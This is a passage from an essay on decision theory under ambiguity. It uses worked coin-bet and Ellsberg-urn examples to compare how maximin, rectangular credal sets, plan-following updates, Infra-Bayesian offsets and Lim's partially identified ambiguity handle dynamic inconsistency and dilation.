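On the left, the agent picks one worst distribution for the whole plan, and on the right it picks one for each result separately. As before, accepting whichever bet comes up is worth +5 cents on the left and −6 cents on the right. If C contains a single distribution, the two sides are equal, and a Bayesian never expects to lose by looking at free information.

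### Evidence that widens the set

The toss leaves the agent's credal set for the other coin unchanged. Sometimes a credal set widens whatever the evidence turns out to be. Philosophers and statisticians call this dilation.

For example, let the agent bet on the fair coin, paying 50 cents to receive $1.10 if it lands heads. The agent values this bet at +5 cents. Someone tosses both coins out of sight and offers to reveal whether they landed the same way. If the chance of heads for the doubtful coin is p, Bayes' rule gives

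P(fair coin heads | same) = ½p / (½p + ½(1 − p)) = p

P(fair coin heads | different) = 1 − p

Either answer turns a probability of exactly 0.5 into an interval from 0.4 to 0.6. The bet's lowest expected value then falls to −6 cents, so the agent knows before hearing the answer that it will want to back out.

Dilation reasonably reflects what the agent has learned, because once the agent knows that the coins match, a bet on the fair coin is also a bet on the doubtful one. The harm comes from a decision rule that values a bet less when its probability interval is wider. An agent following E-admissibility would have the same wide interval but could still take the bet.

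### Pick two of three

Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad* explains why a general theory of ambiguity aversion can't avoid this kind of trouble. It distinguishes dynamic consistency, which means carrying out the plan one judged best beforehand, from consequentialism, which means basing each choice only on the remaining uncertainty and the payoffs still available. A consequentialist agent ignores what it has already done and what would have happened otherwise.

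Savage's method for working out what an agent should prefer after an event is to assume that both options pay the same if the event doesn't happen, and then see which one the agent prefers in advance. Here the event is that the bookmaker offers the heads bet. If the agent gets nothing when the event doesn't happen, it compares "accept only the heads bet" with "decline either bet" and prefers to decline. If it gets the tails bet when the event doesn't happen, it compares "accept whichever bet comes up" with "accept only the tails bet" and prefers to accept. So the method gives different answers depending on what the agent would have got if the bookmaker hadn't offered the heads bet.

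The Sure-Thing Principle rules out this kind of switch. Siniscalchi notes that the principle combined with Savage's method is equivalent to consequentialism combined with dynamic consistency. Ellsberg's choices violate the principle, so a theory that allows them must relax either consequentialism or dynamic consistency. Theorists can keep both only by restricting which attitudes to ambiguity they allow.

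### Al-Najjar and Weinstein's critique

In *The ambiguity aversion literature: A critical assessment* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that these consequences discredit Ellsberg's choices. They think someone tempted by those choices should find them "absurd" after seeing what they lead to over time.

One of their examples uses Ellsberg's three-colour urn, which holds thirty red balls and sixty that are black or yellow. A person can choose now between betting on "red or yellow" and betting on "black or yellow", or can first learn whether the drawn ball is yellow. If it is, they win. If it isn't, they choose between red and black.

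A maximin agent initially prefers to bet on "black or yellow", which has a chance of exactly 2/3. But after learning that the ball isn't yellow, it thinks the chance of red is between 1/3 and 1 and the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3, so it picks red. By waiting, it ends up with a bet on "red or yellow", whose chance could be as low as 1/3. An agent that foresees this chooses immediately and turns down the free information. If the prize is $100 and utility equals money, it would pay up to $33 to avoid being told.

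An agent that doesn't foresee its own change of mind can do worse. Suppose it chooses between a red ticket that pays $100 and a second ticket that pays $101. The second ticket is on black if a fair coin lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails, so it has a one-third chance of winning whatever the urn contains. The agent chooses the second ticket because its prize is larger. After the toss, it holds a bet on one unknown colour, whose lowest possible expected value is zero, so it will pay $10 to exchange that bet for a red ticket. Whichever ball is drawn, it ends up $10 worse off than if it had chosen the red ticket at the start.

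An agent may also avoid reversals by letting its earlier choices affect what it now prefers. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that this resembles honouring sunk costs, as when someone keeps paying for a failing project because of the money already spent on it.

Siniscalchi agrees that an agent who fails to foresee its change of mind is irrational, because it can end up with a strictly dominated result. He defends the agent who foresees it, arguing that this agent values commitment and sometimes has to give up information to get it, but doesn't dislike information itself. If it could bind itself to "black or yellow", learning about the ball would do it no harm. He also argues that theorists should let people reconsider their preferences before judging those preferences. If someone thinks it over and keeps preferences that change over time, he attributes any embarrassment a theorist feels about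 them solely to the theorist's own taste.

This is a good defence of ambiguity aversion as a taste. A person who leaves their credit card at home to avoid overspending is also acting sensibly, given what they expect to want later. But the defence doesn't give a reason for the later preference. In the coin example, the agent has the same credal set before and after the toss and has learned nothing about the bias. A derivation of pessimism from reasons has to explain why the agent should now refuse a bet that it had good reason to accept a minute earlier.

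Nehring agrees with the critics' main point, that existing theories fail to show that Ellsberg's choices are rational responses to ambiguity. But his own robust choices also violate standard consistency conditions, and he considers these violations legitimate.

### "Why ain't you rich?"

Soares rejects the maximin rule outright in *Knightian uncertainty*. He argues partly that an agent can't avoid betting, since inaction and delay are also choices with uncertain results. He then imagines asking someone who follows the rule, "Why ain't you rich?" If they answer that nature is hostile, he points to the money he has made by playing the same games.

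Over a thousand single coin bets with an average chance of winning of 0.5, Soares would expect to gain $50, while the pessimist would gain nothing. But if the average chance were 0.4, Soares would lose $60 unless he learned from his losses in time. The pessimist can answer that Soares was lucky to get the better coins.

That answer doesn't work when a fair toss picks the bet. An agent that accepts in advance expects 5 cents more than one that looks and refuses, at every bias in the pessimist's own credal set, so the objection no longer depends on a Bayesian's view of which coins are likely.

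### Adding distributions to the set

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed a repair that economists often use in applied work. Their agent works backwards, as a chess player might. It finds the worst case after each possible observation, then takes the worst case over the probabilities of the observations:

V(a) = min over μ of Σ μ(y)·[ min over P in C of E_P[u(a) | y] ]

Choosing a new worst case after each observation agrees with choosing a single worst case at the start if the credal set is rectangular. A rectangular set contains every combination of a distribution for the observations with separately chosen distributions for what follows each one. An agent can make any set rectangular by adding the missing combinations.

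In the coin example, the enlarged set includes a distribution in which the chance of heads is 0.4 whenever the bookmaker offers the heads bet and 0.6 whenever the bookmaker offers the tails bet. The lowest value of accepting whichever bet is offered is now −6 cents, so the agent declines to bet both before and after the toss. It is consistent and just as pessimistic, but it had to allow for a link between the coins that it knew did not exist.

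The drawback is easier to see in the three-colour urn. The next table shows each ticket's lowest chance of winning under the original credal set and under the set made rectangular for an agent that will learn whether the ball is yellow.

| Ticket | Original set | Rectangular set |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Black | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 |

The new set allows probabilities of red from 1/9 to 1, even though the agent knows that exactly thirty of the ninety balls are red. The agent now prefers "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", which reverses Ellsberg's second choice.

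If the agent expected to learn whether the ball was red instead, the original set would already be rectangular and the agent would keep Ellsberg's choices. Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, warns that statisticians often call a set rectangular without saying what the agent will observe and in what order. A set that is rectangular when the agent learns the unknown quantity before seeing the data generally isn't rectangular when the agent sees the data first, which is the order that matters in practice. Lim cites a result by Ellis showing that if every observation is possible under every value of the unknown quantity, a set can be rectangular for both orders only if it contains a single prior.

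### Keeping to the plan

A simpler fix is to choose a plan at the start and carry it out. The agent in the coin example then buys whichever bet the bookmaker offers. The agent would still refuse a heads bet if that were the only bet the bookmaker ever had to sell, so some pessimism remains.

But the agent's decision now depends on offers that nobody made. Suppose the agent meets a bookmaker selling the heads bet and asks what it would have planned before it knew which bet was for sale. Let h be the probability that the bookmaker would offer the heads bet rather than the tails bet. Accepting whichever bet is offered has an expected value of 16 − 22h cents if the chance of heads is 0.4 and 22h − 6 cents if it is 0.6. If the agent can't randomise its answers, it should accept when h is between 3/11 and 8/11 and refuse otherwise, even though the coin and the bet in front of it are the same in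 both cases. The agent must also decide how far back to imagine planning from, and it may have no good estimate of h.

The usual method, prior-by-prior updating, applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed updating only some of the distributions, chosen so that the agent's original plan still looks best. For example, if the heads bet comes up, the agent might keep only the distributions that put the chance of heads between 5/11 and 0.6, under which the bet never has a negative expected value. If the tails bet comes up, it might keep those that put the chance of heads between 0.4 and 6/11.

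As Siniscalchi describes it, this approach allows any attitude to ambiguity and preserves dynamic consistency, but the agent's preferences after learning something depend on the whole original problem and on what it planned to do. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that such an agent distorts its beliefs to fit its earlier actions, with no independent reason. Siniscalchi replies that dependence on the past is the point of the approach, though he shares some of their discomfort about giving up consequentialism. The objection seems right if the retained interval is supposed to express a belief, because a fair toss is no evidence that the other coin leans towards heads. The interval makes better sense as a way to keep the agent following its plan.

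A more familiar rule keeps only the distributions under which the observed result was most probable. This happens to work for the three-colour urn. Learning that the ball isn't yellow leaves only the distribution with no yellow balls, so black has a 2/3 chance and the agent sticks with black. But in the coin example, the observed result of the fair toss is equally probable whatever the doubtful coin's bias, so the agent discards nothing and still changes its mind.

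### An offset for the branches not reached

Infra-Bayesian agents keep all the distributions but attach an extra number to each. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, an early account of the theory that Appel and Kosoy posted online, explains why with a small game. The agent sees how a fair coin lands, then says "heads" or "tails". There are two possible environments. In COPY, the agent receives 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it receives 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it receives 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has no probabilities for the two environments.

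Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. If the agent can't randomise, the best worst-case plan is to say "tails" on heads as well. That plan earns an average of 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, while naming the side that came up earns 1 in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS.

Now the coin lands heads. If the agent only considers what it can still win, each word earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so it is indifferent. To recover the plan, it has to add the expected reward from the other branch, where it would have said "tails". This is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, because that branch had a probability of ½. In general, let y be what the agent has observed and b(P) the expected utility that its plan would have earned after all other observations if P were true. The agent scores an option by

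V(a | y) = min over P in C of { P(y)·E_P[u(a) | y] + b(P) }

| Word after heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent says "tails", as it planned. The formula always gives the planned choice because each score is the value of the whole plan, calculated from the point the agent has reached.

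Diffractor and Vanessa add that the right answer depends on what the agent would have done in the other branch. If it had foolishly committed to saying "heads" after tails, the offsets would be 0 and 0.25, and it should now say "heads".

In the coin example, suppose the heads bet is offered and the agent would have accepted the tails bet. The offset is +8 cents if the chance is 0.4 and −3 cents if it is 0.6. Accepting the heads bet brings both totals to +5 cents, while refusing leaves a lowest total of −3 cents, so the agent accepts. If it would have refused the tails bet, the offsets are zero and it refuses the heads bet too. The update therefore keeps the agent to its original plan, whether that plan was good or bad, and the agent still has to choose the plan at the start.

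This is the most systematic of the repairs that hold the agent to a plan, because the agent doesn't have to pretend that the toss was evidence about the coin. The repair gives up consequentialism instead, so two agents with the same information can face the same bet and choose differently because of what each would have gained in a situation both know did not occur.

### When can the agent wait for the data?

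Statisticians often prefer to take the worst case after seeing the data, because the calculation is easier and the choice can't look wrong as soon as the data arrive. They usually call this the more conservative approach, and Lim asks when that is true.

In Lim's main example, a study estimates a policy's effect in one population, and a decision-maker must choose whether to approve it in another. The effect in the study population is −2 or +2, with equal probability. The effect in the target population is within 1 of that figure, so it is between −3 and −1 or between +1 and +3. The study reports the correct sign with probability q. The decision-maker also believes that the effect in the target population is zero on average.

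Before the study, approving the policy whatever it reports therefore has an expected effect of exactly zero. After an unfavourable report, the lowest expected effect is −3(2q − 1), and after a favourable one it is 2q − 1. These average to

½·[−3(2q − 1)] + ½·(2q − 1) = −(2q − 1)

With an accuracy of 90 per cent, the average of the two worst cases is −0.8, and it falls further as the study becomes more accurate. After a bad report, the decision-maker assumes possible effects of −3 and +3, and after a good report, −1 and +1. With a perfectly accurate study, the worst cases are −3 and +1 with equal chance, so their average is −1, although the decision-maker was sure at the start that the average effect was zero.

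Lim argues that this relies on beliefs the decision-maker had already ruled out, so it isn't caution. The problem disappears without the belief that the effect averages zero. A set that allows any effects within the two ranges contains the combination of −3 and +1, so the policy's worst expected effect is −1 both before the study and on average after it.

Lim calls the general condition partially identified ambiguity. The agent must have a single prior over everything the data could reveal, here the effect in the study population, and be ambiguous only about the rest. Its set of priors must also let the possibilities in each case combine freely. If all the priors predict the same data and the unknown quantity has a closed and bounded range, this condition holds exactly when averaging the updated sets of priors gives back the original set. Lim concludes that statisticians should take the worst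 case after seeing the data only under this condition.

The condition excludes some natural ways of building a credal set. Limiting the relative entropy between a benchmark prior and its alternatives generally violates the condition, because the alternatives may disagree about things the data can reveal. Setting a separate limit for each case the data can distinguish satisfies it. The priors in a set that satisfies the condition all predict the same data, so Bayes' rule would leave a second-order probability over them unchanged, and it wouldn't help the agent choose between them.

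Lim also proves that, under this condition, a more informative study is never worth less than a less informative one to an agent that applies the worst-case rule after seeing the data. This rules out one form of information aversion. But the theorem compares studies whose results the agent will see, so it doesn't cover an agent that would rather commit before seeing any results.

The coin example trivially meets Lim's condition, because the toss reveals nothing about the doubtful coin and the updated set therefore equals the original one after either result. The agent still refuses a bet it would have accepted before the toss. The condition ensures that the agent adds no new beliefs about the coin itself, but it lets an imaginary opponent choose the coin's bias after seeing the toss. Lim regards this extra freedom as real conservatism, since no data could refute a link between the observation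 and something the data can't reveal. This defence is reasonable in the policy example, where whatever distorts the study's report might also affect how well its findings carry over, but it is much weaker for a toss that the agent knows is independent of the coin.

### A refutation or a limit?

Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms concern preferences at one moment, and so do the axioms used to derive maximin from caution. Inconsistency over time therefore doesn't contradict the theorems that lead to maximin. An agent can satisfy all the axioms and still need a separate principle for what to do when information arrives.

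This problem is more serious for anyone who wants to derive worst-case rules from Bayesian reasoning. A single-prior Bayesian is both consequentialist and dynamically consistent. Anyone who thinks reason requires both, whatever the agent might learn, must accept the Sure-Thing Principle and reject Ellsberg's choices. They therefore cannot hold that Bayesian reasoning entails general ambiguity aversion.

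Under Bewley's unanimity rule, with every distribution updated by Bayes' rule, the reversal comes from how the agent settles choices it can't rank. Before the toss, it can't rank "accept only the heads bet" against "decline either bet", or "accept whichever bet comes up" against "accept only the tails bet". After the heads bet comes up, it still can't rank accepting against declining, so its judgements remain consistent. It departs from its plan only if it then settles the choice by caution or by staying with the status quo. An agent with the same credal set could follow the plan instead.

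The multiplier rule can have the same problem as maximin. With θ at $2, the multiplier agent accepts a known fair toss between the bets but refuses each bet alone, so it would also accept in advance and refuse after looking. It can avoid the reversal by distrusting the fair toss as much as the coin, but then it makes the same choices as a more risk-averse Bayesian.

Inconsistency over time therefore limits an agent that uses a worst-case rule, but it doesn't refute the rule. If the agent sticks to its plans, it has to stop refusing bets when one bet it might be offered hedges another, and it becomes less pessimistic as a single plan covers more of its life. If it instead makes its set of probability distributions rectangular, it can keep refusing those bets, but it must also consider distributions that its evidence may rule out.
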